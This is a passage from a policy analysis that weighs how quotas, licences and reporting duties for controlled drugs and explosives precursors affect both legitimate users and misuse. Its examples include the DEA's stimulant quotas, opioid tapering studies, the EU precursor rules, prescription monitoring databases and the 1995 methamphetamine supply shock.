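Besides its faster procedures for some research, the 2025 fentanyl law removed several smaller obstacles. A scientist using the faster route now sends the DEA a notice with the name of the substance, the quantity, proof that the project is eligible and evidence of state authorisation, as BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026) explains. The text of the law from the U.S. Congress adds that:

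- colleagues at the same institution can work under one scientist's registration, unless the DEA objects within 30 days;
- one registration can cover several sites in the same city or county;
- a registered scientist who takes up another drug in the same schedule, or a less restrictive one, doesn't automatically need a new inspection;
- a registered scientist can make small quantities of the drug for the research without registering as a manufacturer.

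The law also protects work in progress when a drug enters Schedule I. Scientists who apply to the DEA within 90 days can continue while it considers their application, but only if they already hold a registration for another Schedule I drug. A chemist who has worked only on unregulated compounds has to stop if their compound falls within a newly controlled class.

Quotas are probably a minor obstacle here. The 2026 national ceiling for most Schedule I drugs is about 30 grams each, but many laboratory tests need only milligrams. The DEA also raises the ceilings when drug developers ask for more, so companies with clinical trials and legal departments can evidently get the amounts they need. It set the 2026 ceiling for psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, above its own proposal. *DEA Boosts Psychedelic Production Quotas For 2027* (Angell, 2026) reports that the agency plans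 much larger quotas for certain psychedelics in 2027.

### The stimulant shortage

Stimulants such as Adderall, which treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), have been scarce in the United States since autumn 2022. People disagree about whether the quotas are to blame.

FDA and DEA (2023) responded in an open letter that a manufacturing delay at one company had started the shortage, at a time of record demand. Pharmacies had dispensed 45.5% more stimulants in 2021 than in 2012. But manufacturers had sold only about 70% of their amphetamine quota in 2022, leaving room for roughly a billion more doses. If that is right, the quota wasn't what limited supply.

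Manufacturers dispute the 70% figure, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald editorial *Adderall shortages could get worse. Blame regulators*. The editorial also mentions that many generic drugs earn too little for a company to expand production at short notice, a cause of shortages that has little to do with quotas.

Wosińska and Graham accept that quota went unused, but argue that individual factories that could produce more can run out of quota even when the national total isn't used up. A company with a broken production line has good reason to keep quota it can't use, since its recent output affects what it gets next year. The DEA believes it can't take quota back from a company that has followed the rules, so it has to ask the company to give it up. It may also hesitate to give more to a competitor while the first company's share sits unused. Raising the national ceiling takes months.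 Of the 383 ceilings the DEA set from 2021 to 2025, it adjusted only 20 mid-year, and it lowered six of those.

During an earlier shortage in 2011 and 2012, patients and legislators pressed the DEA for higher ceilings, and by 2014 the agency had nearly doubled the amphetamine quota, from 25.3 to 49 million grams, according to RAPS's *Government Report Slams DEA for Oversight of Drug*. During the current shortage, it raised the ceiling for lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) by 24%, eight weeks after the FDA asked, as Fierce Pharma's *DEA raises production limits on Takeda's ADHD drug Vyvanse and generics* reports. In October 2025 it raised the ceiling for d-amphetamine, the main ingredient of Adderall, by 25%. Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time* quotes the agency as saying that medical supply was already adequate and the extra was for product development. Yet the FDA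 still listed key stimulants as in shortage in February 2026. A national ceiling that was too low can't fully explain why shortages continued after these increases. Other possible explanations are that quota went to the wrong factories at the wrong time and that profits were thin.

Sales of a widely used branded drug normally fall by 75% to 85% within six months of generic competition, but Vyvanse's sales declined only modestly after it lost exclusivity in August 2023. Wosińska and Graham infer that the DEA must have given the quota to the brand instead of the generic companies. They may be right, but generic companies can also have trouble starting production, and outsiders can't easily check because the DEA keeps companies' individual figures confidential.

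On 29 September 2023, the DEA refused outright to grant Ascent Pharmaceuticals a quota for that year, which the company had applied for in mid-2022. Ascent's court filing put its share of the country's generic ADHD medicines at about 20%. The agency lacked confidence in the company's records, according to Pain News Network's *Lawsuits Accuse DEA of ‘Incompetence’ in Regulating Drug Supply*. An appeals court declined to order the DEA to grant the quota but agreed to hear the case quickly, according to Justia's *Ascent Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* (2023). The DEA may have had good grounds, since diversion from a factory would produce unreliable records. But the refusal removed a large supplier during a shortage, and other companies couldn't take over Ascent's share without quota decisions of their own.

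The quotas probably didn't start the shortage, but they seem likely to have prolonged it. The DEA has since proposed collecting more data on companies' production cycles. In comments published by Brookings (2026), health economists replied that complexity and delay are a much bigger problem than gaps in the agency's data.

Shortages can leave the patients who need the drug most without it, because access often depends on who can phone or drive to more pharmacies (Brookings, *Bound by quota*, 2026). That is a particularly bad way to ration a medicine for people who have trouble with planning and attention. In *Everything's a Challenge* (Johnson, Stjepanovic and colleagues, 2024), patients said the shortage had damaged their work, studies and relationships, and that the rules against misuse made it harder to find a pharmacy with stock.

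A short delay in treatment is dangerous for some conditions, including epilepsy, and several epilepsy drugs are controlled. For *When regulation disrupts treatment*, Sepulveda, Shegog and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 adults who had taken part in an epilepsy trial. One asked for a refill two weeks early, but the pharmacy couldn't process it because of the restrictions on controlled drugs. By the time it could, it had none in stock, and the patient ran out and had two or three seizures. The study also describes a separate survey in which 96% of 236 clinicians said they had seen patients have seizures after missing doses of a controlled epilepsy drug. The survey shows that these seizures happen but not how often, because it would count a clinician who had seen only one such patient in a whole career. Patients also had trouble telling the drug rules apart from their insurers' limits on early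 refills, and researchers would have the same trouble measuring the effect of either.

### Morphine in poor countries

The largest exclusion is outside the United States. In 2018 the *Lancet* Commission on palliative care and pain relief estimated that the world distributed 298.5 tonnes of medical opioids a year, measured as morphine, between 2010 and 2013. Low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes, or 0.03%. *Access to palliative care* gives 0.03% as the share of low- and middle-income countries together, which have 83% of the world's people. That can't be right, because the same article puts rich countries' share at 94%, but the gap is very large either way. The article also says that Haiti gets about 1% of the pain relief it needs, while the United States gets 31 times what it needs.

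More recent figures show an improvement. UNODC's *Opioids for Medical Use* reports that between 2015 and 2024 the opioid supply per person rose by 263% in low- and middle-income countries and fell by 15% in rich ones. Poorer countries still have less than 6% as much per person as rich ones. These figures imply that they had less than about 1.4% as much in 2015.

Much of that improvement may not be pain relief, since a country's total can rise without cancer patients getting more morphine. Methadone and buprenorphine, which mostly treat addiction, made up 37% of medical opioids in 2024, according to UNODC's *Opioids for medical use*. Another 34% were preparations often used in cough syrups, and 29% were opioids used only for moderate to severe pain.

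A shortage of the drug itself isn't the cause. According to an INCB press release, the board's latest annual report found global supply sufficient overall, although many countries had difficulty buying medicines that contain morphine. INCB (2026) describes unequal access to affordable opioids as a continuing challenge.

Poverty explains only part of the unmet need for pain relief, because generic morphine is cheap. The *Lancet* Commission estimated that meeting this need worldwide would cost $145 million a year if every country could pay the lowest prices that rich countries pay. Kazakhstan, a middle-income country, could afford its share but meets only about 10% of its need, according to *Challenges for Developing Palliative Care Services in Resource-Limited Settings of Kazakhstan*. The same article notes that adequate pain relief for a child costs less than a dollar a day.

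India provides the best evidence against the drug laws. In 1985 it passed a narcotics act with long prison terms and a complicated set of state licences for hospitals that wanted morphine. Medical use fell by about 97% over the next twelve years, even though the country was growing richer. Parliament simplified the licences in 2014, but many doctors had by then trained and practised without ever using morphine. As with the buprenorphine waiver, the habit of not using the drug persisted after the rule changed, so use recovered slowly.

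Relaxing the law isn't enough. Uganda makes its own oral morphine and has let specially trained nurses prescribe it since 2004, but *Perceptions of Barriers to Using Opioid Analgesics* reports that the morphine reaches only 2.3% of the people who need it. The paper lists barriers in African countries that stem from control (restrictive laws and prescribers' fear of making mistakes) and from poverty (poor training and no budget for imports). Low profit margins on morphine and a high risk of liability also deter manufacturers, according to *Towards opioid access without excess*.

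The UN convention alone can't explain why use of these medicines differs so much between countries, because it binds both Germany and Kazakhstan, and Germany uses several hundred times as much per person. How each government applies the convention matters far more. Control rules plausibly account for most of the collapse in India's use, but for only a modest part of the shortage in a country with few doctors and clinics. Nobody has produced a credible estimate of how much of the worldwide shortage is due to control rules.

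### Patients whose doses were cut

The United States had the opposite problem, and its attempt to fix this harmed some people who were already taking opioids. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to taper (gradually lower) a patient's dose if the harms outweighed the benefits. Some states and health systems went further and set strict dose limits with few exceptions.

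In 2021 Agnoli and colleagues published a study of 113,618 patients who had been on stable, fairly high doses of opioids for a year. After tapering, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, against 5.5 for patients who weren't tapered. The rates of mental health crises, such as suicide attempts, were 7.6 and 3.3. If tapering caused the whole difference, it led to one additional overdose or withdrawal episode a year for every 26 patients tapered.

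Oliva and colleagues (2020) studied almost 1.4 million veterans and found that stopping opioids was followed by a higher risk of death from overdose or suicide, and that the risk grew with the length of treatment. *Gender Differences in Depression and Sex Hormones* gives hazard ratios, which compare the rate of death after stopping with the rate in patients who continued, rising from 1.67 for people treated for 30 days or less to 6.77 for those treated for more than 400 days.

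But doctors are more likely to taper the dose of a patient who seems depressed, drinks heavily or runs out of pills early, and such patients are already more likely to overdose. Tapering could therefore look harmful even if it had no effect.

One remedy is to compare patients with themselves, which removes the effect of any difference between patients that stays constant. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, compared 19,377 patients before their taper with the same patients one to two years after it began. Overdoses and withdrawal episodes were 57% more frequent in the later period, and mental health crises were 52% more frequent. This method doesn't help if a doctor tapered a patient's dose because the patient was getting worse.

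Another remedy is to exclude patients with signs of misuse, as *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* did in analyzing 415,123 episodes of stable treatment. Tapering was followed by a small absolute increase in overdose or suicide, but stopping abruptly showed no significant difference from keeping the dose unchanged. If losing the drug harms patients, losing it suddenly should harm them more. Either too few patients stopped abruptly for the study to detect the harm, or some of the apparent effect of tapering comes from differences between the patients who were tapered and those who were not.

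Other results depend on the patient. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* linked stopping opioids in British Columbia to more overdoses, especially among people with a diagnosed opioid addiction. But among people with that diagnosis who weren't receiving medication for it, tapering was linked to fewer overdoses. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* found a lower risk when doctors began to taper within three months of a patient reaching long-term high-dose use. An initial dose cut of 20% to 40% was linked to a 60% lower risk.

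These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a patient three months into high doses can often come down safely, while someone with years of dependence may not be able to. CDC (2022) cites evidence of both benefit and harm, including a study in which stopping opioids was associated with fewer overdoses but more suicides. *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, by Dhillon, Gou and colleagues, reviewed 15 studies, all of them observational. None of the studies described here separates patients whose doctors judged that they needed a lower dose from patients whose doctors were following a limit, and only outcomes in the second group would show the effect of the limits.

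### What the exclusion bought

The regulators had good reason to act. From the late 1990s, American doctors prescribed opioids for back pain, dental work and much else, and drug companies assured them that addiction was rare. Sales roughly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010, and deaths from prescription opioids rose about as fast. The closed system didn't prevent this, because most of the pills moved through it lawfully. The DEA itself approved the increases, more than quadrupling its ceiling for oxycodone production between 2002 and 2013.

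Since 2015 the DEA has cut the ceilings for oxycodone and hydrocodone by more than 70%, according to *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*. Some of the people who couldn't get pills as a result will have been misusers or future addicts. A teenager who doesn't get thirty oxycodone tablets after having a wisdom tooth out loses very little and avoids a small risk of disaster. Such patients benefit from being excluded, so v in the earlier formula is negative for them.

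The benefit is harder to find in the death figures. *Prescription Opioid Use among Patients with Chronic Noncancer Pain* reports that prescription opioids fell from 36% of American overdose deaths in 2017 to 17.9% in 2020. By the article's own counts, the 2017 share was 24% (17,029 of 70,237), and the 36% appears to be the share of opioid deaths alone. The number of deaths involving prescription opioids fell by less than 4%, to 16,416, and their share fell mainly because illicit fentanyl killed many more people. Still, many people who died with a prescription opioid in their blood had also taken fentanyl, which hides any improvement. Without the cuts, the number might also have kept rising.

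Even if tighter prescribing saved lives, the quotas may not be the reason. Wosińska and Graham attribute most of the progress to measures closer to the patient: prescription monitoring, the 2016 guideline, insurers' rules and the prosecution of "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone. A quota limits the supply to hospitals as well as to pill mills. Injectable morphine, for example, has been in shortage since 2017. Injectable opioids use less than 5% of the relevant ceilings, which the DEA gives as a reason why shortages of them don't usually require a higher ceiling. Their small share is also a reason to be generous with them, since a hospital reserve would add very little to what anyone could divert.

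Congress repeatedly blamed the DEA for the pills it had allowed, but seldom holds hearings about patients who go without morphine. An enforcement agency in that position will tend to err towards refusal. In *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, Wosinska proposes moving the quotas to the FDA, and Canada and Britain already give health authorities the main responsibility for medical use. But a health agency would have its own biases, and the FDA approved the opioids and the labels that companies used to sell them.

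Much of the harm to existing patients was also avoidable. Stricter prescribing helps mostly by keeping people from starting opioids, while the harm in the tapering studies falls on people who have taken them for years. Limiting new prescriptions but leaving existing patients' treatment to their doctors would have kept most of the benefit and done much less harm.

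## Keeping records and reporting suspicious purchases

Quotas and licences keep some people from goods they need. Governments can instead allow sales but require sellers to record them and report suspicious ones to the police. This puts x in the earlier formula, the share of legitimate users who go without, close to zero. It may also reduce substitution, because buyers who are refused can try another shop, whereas buyers who don't know they have been reported may carry on while the police watch.

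The drawback is that the misuser now has the goods, so someone has to act on the record in time.

Governments monitor purchases of both explosives precursors and prescription drugs in this way. Bomb attacks are so rare that researchers can barely measure the effect of monitoring precursors, but prescription records have given economists plenty of data.

### The European rules on explosives precursors

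The EU's first regulation on these chemicals took effect in September 2014. It barred private buyers from having seven of them above set concentrations, and for eleven others it only required suspicious purchases to be reported. But a country could make exceptions to the ban, either by licensing private buyers or by "registration", which let anyone buy if the seller wrote down who they were. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), twelve countries banned all seven chemicals for private buyers, eight licensed all seven, and eight mixed the systems.

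Registration worked badly. After many attacks, investigators reportedly found that the terrorists had bought precursors at several places and registered under their real names. Someone planning to die in an attack has little reason to hide their identity. The register entries were accurate but useless unless they reached the police before the attack.

The current law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), has applied since February 2021 and abolished registration. It moved two chemicals from the reportable list to the restricted one:

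| | Restricted | Reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chemicals | 9 | 9 |
| Example | Hydrogen peroxide above 12% | Acetone, found in nail polish remover |
| Private buyers | Banned, though a country may license four of the nine | Free to buy |
| Businesses | Seller checks identity, trade and intended use | Free to buy |
| Seller must report suspicious purchases | Yes | Yes |

The duty to report also covers the restricted chemicals at concentrations below the limit.

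Each EU country still chooses whether to ban private buyers or license them. France, Italy and Poland have bans, while the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden issue licences, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). A licence lasts up to three years and has a maximum concentration for each chemical, which is 35% for hydrogen peroxide. The licensing authority considers whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how they will store it, and whether they have a criminal record anywhere in the EU.

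Businesses and farms need no licence, but the seller has to ask what the chemical is for, judge whether that fits the customer's trade, and keep the details for 18 months. The seller can skip these questions for a regular customer if it asked them within the past year and the order is similar to earlier ones.

A purchase is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds to think the buyer intends to make explosives. The regulation lists some signs, such as a customer who can't plausibly explain the intended use, wants unusual quantities or combinations, won't show identification, or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The seller may refuse the sale or complete it, but either way must report it within 24 hours of becoming suspicious. Every country must run a contact point that takes reports day and night. Sellers, business users and licence holders must also report significant losses and thefts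 within 24 hours of discovering them.

Online marketplaces have lighter duties than sellers because the law treats them as intermediaries. They don't have to check a buyer's identity or licence, but they must tell their sellers about the rules, help them comply, and have reasonable procedures for spotting and reporting suspicious purchases. A marketplace with such procedures isn't liable for the purchases it misses. The EU may impose stricter duties on marketplaces for drug precursors. *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 two committees of the European Parliament backed draft rules that would make marketplaces verify a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live.

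Britain had left the EU by the time the new regulation applied. It kept its licences for private buyers, and in October 2023 it adopted similar reporting duties for shops and marketplaces.

### Costs and early results

The European Commission estimated that reporting suspicious purchases takes about one working day a month, or around 5% of a full-time job, apparently for each company. For public authorities, the most burdensome task was processing registrations and licence applications. To predict the cost of the new regulation, the Commission's consultants asked the affected businesses and officials to rate each measure's effect as slight (under 10%), moderate (10–30%) or significant (over 30%), and added up the scores. This method is good enough for ranking options but is a poor guide to compliance costs in euros.

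Excluding private buyers probably does little harm. They accounted for about 1.5% of the market in 2010, before any of these restrictions, and many of them could use a weaker product. Licence applications have fallen every year, which the Commission takes as a sign that people have switched. But some shops stopped selling restricted chemicals even to customers with licences, much as some American pharmacies won't stock more opioids. So some of the fall in applications may come from people who concluded that a licence would be no use to them.

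The rules are harder to apply in farming. The German trade association Der Agrarhandel's *EU-Verordnung 2019/1148 über Ausgangsstoffe für Explosivstoffe* (2025) supports the regulation's aim but calls for an urgent revision, because the association's members have serious trouble applying it to fertiliser. Der Agrarhandel is an interest group, but fertiliser is also the product that buyers most normally order in large quantities.

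According to a European Parliament summary of the Commission's 2017 review, the first regulation reduced the amount of precursors on the market and led sellers to report more suspicious purchases. Some countries also recorded fewer police cases involving precursors. These findings don't show how many attacks the rules prevented. Reports may have increased because there were more plots, or because sellers became more vigilant or more nervous.

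The 2019 regulation required the Commission to publish an evaluation by 2 February 2026. A public consultation closed in June 2025, but the Commission was still working on the evaluation that November, and no results appear to be public yet. The European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* lists the consultation's topics, including costs, effectiveness and the effect on fundamental rights. The planned revision may extend the rules to other high-risk chemicals that attackers could misuse, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*.

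Bomb-makers have changed their methods. The Commission can add reportable chemicals or alter the concentration limits without going through the full legislative process, but EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710* (2023) shows that it did neither between July 2019 and October 2023 because it saw no need. The document also quotes Europol, the EU's police agency, as finding that the explosive used in most of the earlier attacks had become less common, while weaker home-made mixtures had become more common. That looks like substitution with r below 1, which would be a partial success. It could also be a change of fashion among people who get their instructions from the same few channels.

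### The American rules

The United States has never had an equivalent system for shops. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The rule the department proposed in 2011 would have required buyers and sellers to register so that officials could check their names against the terrorist watch list. Sellers would also have had to keep records and report thefts and losses within 24 hours.

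The department's central estimate of the rule's cost was about $96 million a year. If we value each life at $6.2 million, roughly the figure the US transport department used at the time, the deaths at Oklahoma City come to about $1.04 billion. On deaths alone, the rule would have paid for itself if it prevented one such attack every eleven years. The case for the rule is stronger if we also count injuries and damage, and weaker if bombers would have switched to another chemical. Nobody knew how often such attacks would happen without the rule, so the calculation did little to show whether it was worth the cost.

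Five years later the department still had not issued a final rule, and in August 2016 it commissioned a study to help it write one, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2017). The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) looked well beyond ammonium nitrate and named ten chemicals as the highest priority. The Oklahoma City bomber used thousands of pounds of material, but a bomb that one person can carry needs far less, an amount a shop can easily supply.

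The study's main concern was retail sales. As Medical Xpress (2017) summarised it, companies track these chemicals through much of the supply chain, but oversight weakens towards the end, and a terrorist could legally buy enough of them in shops. Federal rules had mostly not covered such sales, including those online (*Greater oversight of precursor chemicals at retail level needed* (2017)). The committee recommended a more rigorous analysis of possible controls and did not prescribe a particular one.

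The federal rules did cover large facilities. From 2007 a chemical security programme required about 3,200 high-risk sites to guard against theft and sabotage. Sites were sending in about 9,000 names a month to be checked against the watch list, and more than a third of inspections had found at least one security gap. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, and the government could no longer inspect the sites or check their staff.

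The American approach for shops is voluntary. A federal campaign called Operation Flashpoint trains businesses to notice and report suspicious purchases, as HSToday describes, but the law doesn't require shops to take part.

### Purchases that sellers reported, and purchases that passed

Most of the evidence that reporting works comes from individual cases. In one of the clearest, in February 2011, a chemical supplier in North Carolina and a freight company each became suspicious of an order by a student in Texas and contacted the authorities. The FBI found plans for a bomb and a list of possible targets, and the student is now serving a life sentence.

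According to the European Commission, a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police stop an attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt in 2015. Officers arrested a couple and found a pipe bomb. The case is a little weaker than the Commission suggests, because the court that convicted the man of weapons offences in 2016 was not satisfied that he had planned to attack the race. The report may have prevented a massacre, or only led police to a dangerous man with no definite plan.

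In other cases, sellers did not report suspicious purchases. In 2009 Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway, bought unusually large amounts of beauty products from shops in Colorado. When an employee remarked on the quantity, he joked that he had a lot of girlfriends. The FBI found him through an intercepted email.

The case of Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in July 2011, is more instructive because part of the system worked. He had registered a farm business, so his order of several tonnes of fertiliser looked ordinary. He had also bought a small amount of a chemical, for about 120 kroner, from an online shop in Poland. Under an international scheme for monitoring trade in precursors, Norwegian customs put him on a list of such buyers and sent it to the security service in December 2010. The list had only a few dozen names, but the service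 did not follow it up in time. An official inquiry concluded in 2012 that the service could have become aware of him before the attack, but that there were no grounds for saying it could and should have prevented the attack.

We can't use cases like these to estimate how often reporting schemes succeed. Investigators reconstruct every purchase after an attack, so the schemes' failures are all on record. Successes are less visible. The Commission says it cannot publish details of many incidents because they might expose weaknesses or endanger investigations, and a plotter who gives up because a shop assistant asked too many questions leaves no record. But people who run reporting schemes have good reason to publicise their successes and to assume that each suspect would have carried out an attack.

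### Why a count of attacks can't show the effect

Comparing the number of attacks before and after a rule can give a misleading picture of its effect. The first European regulation took effect in September 2014, and deaths from terrorist bombings in the EU rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, but nobody thinks the regulation caused the rise.

Even without such a wave of terrorism, there are too few attacks to tell whether a rule works. The Commission names five attacks with home-made explosives between 2015 and 2019, in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green and Lyon, or about one a year. Suppose attacks happen independently at that rate, and a new rule halves the rate, which would be an extraordinary success. We would expect five attacks in the five years before the rule and two or three in the five years after. By chance, there would still be at least as many attacks after the rule as before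 it about 23% of the time.

Researchers would need about 47 years of data from before the rule and another 47 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Terrorism, chemistry and policing would all have changed many times in that period. A change of less than half would take even longer to detect.

The counts are also unreliable. The European Commission states that every terrorist attack with explosives in the EU since 2000 has killed at least one person, but the Basque group ETA set off many bombs in those years that killed nobody.

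Researchers could instead count something more frequent, such as foiled plots or police seizures. Those counts depend on how hard the police look, and a successful reporting scheme should at first increase them. It would be more promising to send trained testers into shops to attempt suspicious purchases and count how many the staff report. This would measure b, the share of misuse that the regime catches, at least for clumsy buyers. It wouldn't measure how many attacks there would have been without the regime.

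### Prescription databases

Opioid misuse is common enough for researchers to study properly. American states run databases, called prescription drug monitoring programmes, in which pharmacies record each controlled medicine they dispense. A doctor can check what other doctors have already prescribed to a patient. One aim is to stop "doctor shopping", in which a patient collects the same drug from several doctors who don't know about one another.

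The early prescription drug databases achieved little, mainly because hardly anyone looked at them. Some states restricted access, and in others only a small share of doctors used the databases, according to NBER's *Do Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce the Misuse of Opioids?*. Some states then began to require doctors to check them. Public Health Post's *Provider Engagement is Key for Effective Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* reports that when New York did so in 2013, the number of registered users rose 14-fold and daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

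Buchmueller and Carey used this difference between states in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (2017). Medicare is the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans, and its records show how many doctors and pharmacies each patient used. The databases had no effect on signs of misuse where doctors did not have to consult them. Where doctors had to, the share of patients getting opioids from five or more doctors fell by about 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by about 15%. The version published in 2018 has the same main result.

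These are imperfect measures of misuse, since a seriously ill patient may have good reason to see five doctors. But *Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse* found the same pattern using deaths and admissions to addiction treatment. Databases alone made no substantial difference, while compulsory checks were associated with less abuse, especially among people aged 18 to 24.

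Buchmueller and Carey also found larger effects where doctors had to check in a broad range of circumstances, not only when they were suspicious. This makes sense because a doctor who already suspects a patient can refuse the prescription without a database. The search is most useful when the patient seems plausible and the doctor would otherwise have learned nothing. Buchmueller's explanation, in the University of Michigan's *Buchmueller says must-access program curbs doctor-shopping for opioids*, is that the search makes doctors aware that some patients are coming to them to seek drugs.

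It's less clear that this saved lives. Some patients who could no longer get pills may have turned to heroin, which is more dangerous. Fink and colleagues reviewed the research on these databases in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2018, and three of the six studies that looked at heroin found more overdoses after states introduced a programme. Kim reported in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021 that heroin deaths rose after states made checks compulsory. If patients did switch to heroin, r was above 1 for them, and the databases could have reduced the misuse they measured while increasing deaths.

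The heroin results have a serious weakness, though, because some of the increase would have happened without compulsory checks. States with the worst opioid problems had the most reason to require checks, and many did so just as heroin and then illicit fentanyl were spreading through the eastern US. The Medicare study can't resolve this because it measured prescriptions, so a patient who switched to heroin would look like a success.

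### A duty to record and a duty to act

New York's database before 2013, the European shops' registers and the Norwegian customs list all contained the relevant information. But doctors in New York mostly didn't check the database, the registers often stayed in the shops, and the agency that received the Norwegian list didn't respond in time. Similarly, a computer system that blocks illegal purchases of cold tablets does more than a paper logbook of sales. More records would not have fixed any of these failures, and the same could be true of the customer data that AI companies keep for study.

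Requiring people to act takes more of their time than requiring them to keep records. If each of New York's 40,000 daily searches takes three minutes, doctors and their staff spend 2,000 hours a day on them, as much as about 250 people working full time. The searches may well be worth that time, but they leave less of it for patients.

The European rules on precursors only partly meet this standard. Sellers have to act when they are suspicious, and this version of the duty worked less well for doctors. It also can't catch someone who makes small purchases in different shops, since each purchase looks innocent. The European Commission knew of buyers who varied the time, method and quantity of their purchases to avoid suspicion. It considered requiring sellers to notify the authorities in real time of every restricted sale to a business, which would have let officials connect the purchases.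 The final regulation left out this requirement.

That was probably a reasonable decision. A patient who gets opioids from six doctors in a month is quite likely to be misusing or selling them, but a cleaning company that buys hydrogen peroxide from six suppliers is almost certainly using it for cleaning. A central database of chemical sales would need a much better way to detect suspicious patterns than the prescription databases do, and there are very few known bomb-makers to learn those patterns from.

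### Privacy and false reports

A prescription database can reveal treatment for anxiety, ADHD or addiction among millions of people who have done nothing wrong. In 2013 a detective in Utah, investigating the theft of drugs from ambulances, searched the prescription records of all 480 employees of a fire service without a warrant. Prosecutors charged two of them over their own prescriptions, which were unrelated to the theft, and later dropped the cases. Utah has required a warrant for such searches since 2015. Oregon also tried to make police get a court order, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the state couldn't impose this on the DEA.

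Databases also produce false alarms. *Wired* reported in 2021 on a woman whose doctor stopped treating her after software gave her a high risk score. She thought the score came from drugs that a vet had prescribed for her dogs. When doctors refuse patients because of such scores, a regime meant only to watch transactions can end up excluding legitimate users.

Chemical sales reveal less about a person than prescriptions do, and European sellers have to keep the details for only 18 months. But a report of a suspicious purchase gives the police a customer's name based on a shop assistant's impression. Some harmless people are vague about their plans or prefer cash, and an assistant's impression may depend on the customer's accent or skin colour. The European Union requires governments to report each year how many such purchases sellers flagged, but not how many of the reports were well founded,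 so we don't know the error rate.

The number of reports is likely to rise if governments strictly enforce the duty to report suspicious purchases, because a seller can be penalized for missing a suspicious purchase but hardly ever for reporting a harmless one. Banks and other financial institutions in the US have a similar duty to report suspicious payments, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023.

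False reports about precursors cost fairly little money. If there were 10,000 for every real plot, and the police spent ten hours on each at €100 an hour, the cost would be €10 million per plot. By comparison, the Commission cites an estimate that bomb attacks cost the EU €779 million in 2015 alone. However, the €10 million figure assumes that officers still spend the full ten hours on each report after clearing several thousand harmless customers.

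## Whether harm falls or moves: drug supply shocks

Studies of the prescription databases can't easily separate a switch to heroin from growth in heroin use that would have happened anyway. A sudden loss of supply is easier to study. If half of a drug's supply disappears within weeks, researchers can date the change precisely and compare places that depended on the lost supply with places that hardly used it.

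### Sources, products and methods

Substitution by source means getting the same good from another supplier. Substitution by product means using a different good for the same purpose. Substitution by method means making the same good in another way, usually from other ingredients. Each leaves different evidence:

| Substitution by | Example | What a study would find |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Mexican methamphetamine replaces American | Use recovers while the original supplier stays shut |
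| Product | Heroin replaces crushed painkillers | Heroin deaths rise most where people had misused the painkiller most |
| Method | Producers start from a different chemical | Seized samples contain different impurities |

A researcher who counts only deaths from the drug in short supply will miss a switch to another drug, and may well mistake that switch for a success. Deaths from all drugs are a safer but noisier measure. A short study can also miss a new supplier, who may need a year to start operating.

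In the net-benefit formula, s is the share who substitute and r is the substitute's relative harm. After a change of source, r stays close to 1 because the drug is the same, so the outcome depends on how quickly s rises. After a change of product, r can take almost any value. A change of method can also alter r if the new process makes the drug purer or cheaper.

### Two precursor suppliers, 1995

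In May 1995 the DEA closed two suppliers that apparently provided more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, addiction treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

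The price was back at its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to theirs within eighteen.

Most other indicators also suggest that the shock had some effect. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003), a commentary on an earlier study of hospital admissions, compares several of them. In San Diego, the share of male arrestees testing positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. Nationally, emergency department reports of methamphetamine fell by 31% in the year after the shock, while reports of other major drugs rose by 6%, so the fall was not part of a general decline in drug use. The effect of an earlier precursor rule, in 1989, is harder to judge because it coincided with a crackdown on Colombian cocaine, and reports of cocaine, heroin and marijuana all fell too.

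But the official price series that Reuter and Caulkins used did not rise in 1995, which is hard to reconcile with a tripling that lasted four months. Survey estimates of the number of new users did not fall either. Price data of this kind are noisy, so the fall in admissions is better established than the rise in price. A federal rule on precursors also took effect that August, and the rule, rather than the closures, may have caused some of the later effect.

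Reuter and Caulkins argue that the benefit of such a shock depends more on the area under the curve than on the height of the spike. If hospital admissions fell by 50% at once and then rose steadily back to their earlier level over eighteen months, the shock prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That seems a good return on closing two companies, but it would be a poor one for a rule that burdened millions of buyers every year.

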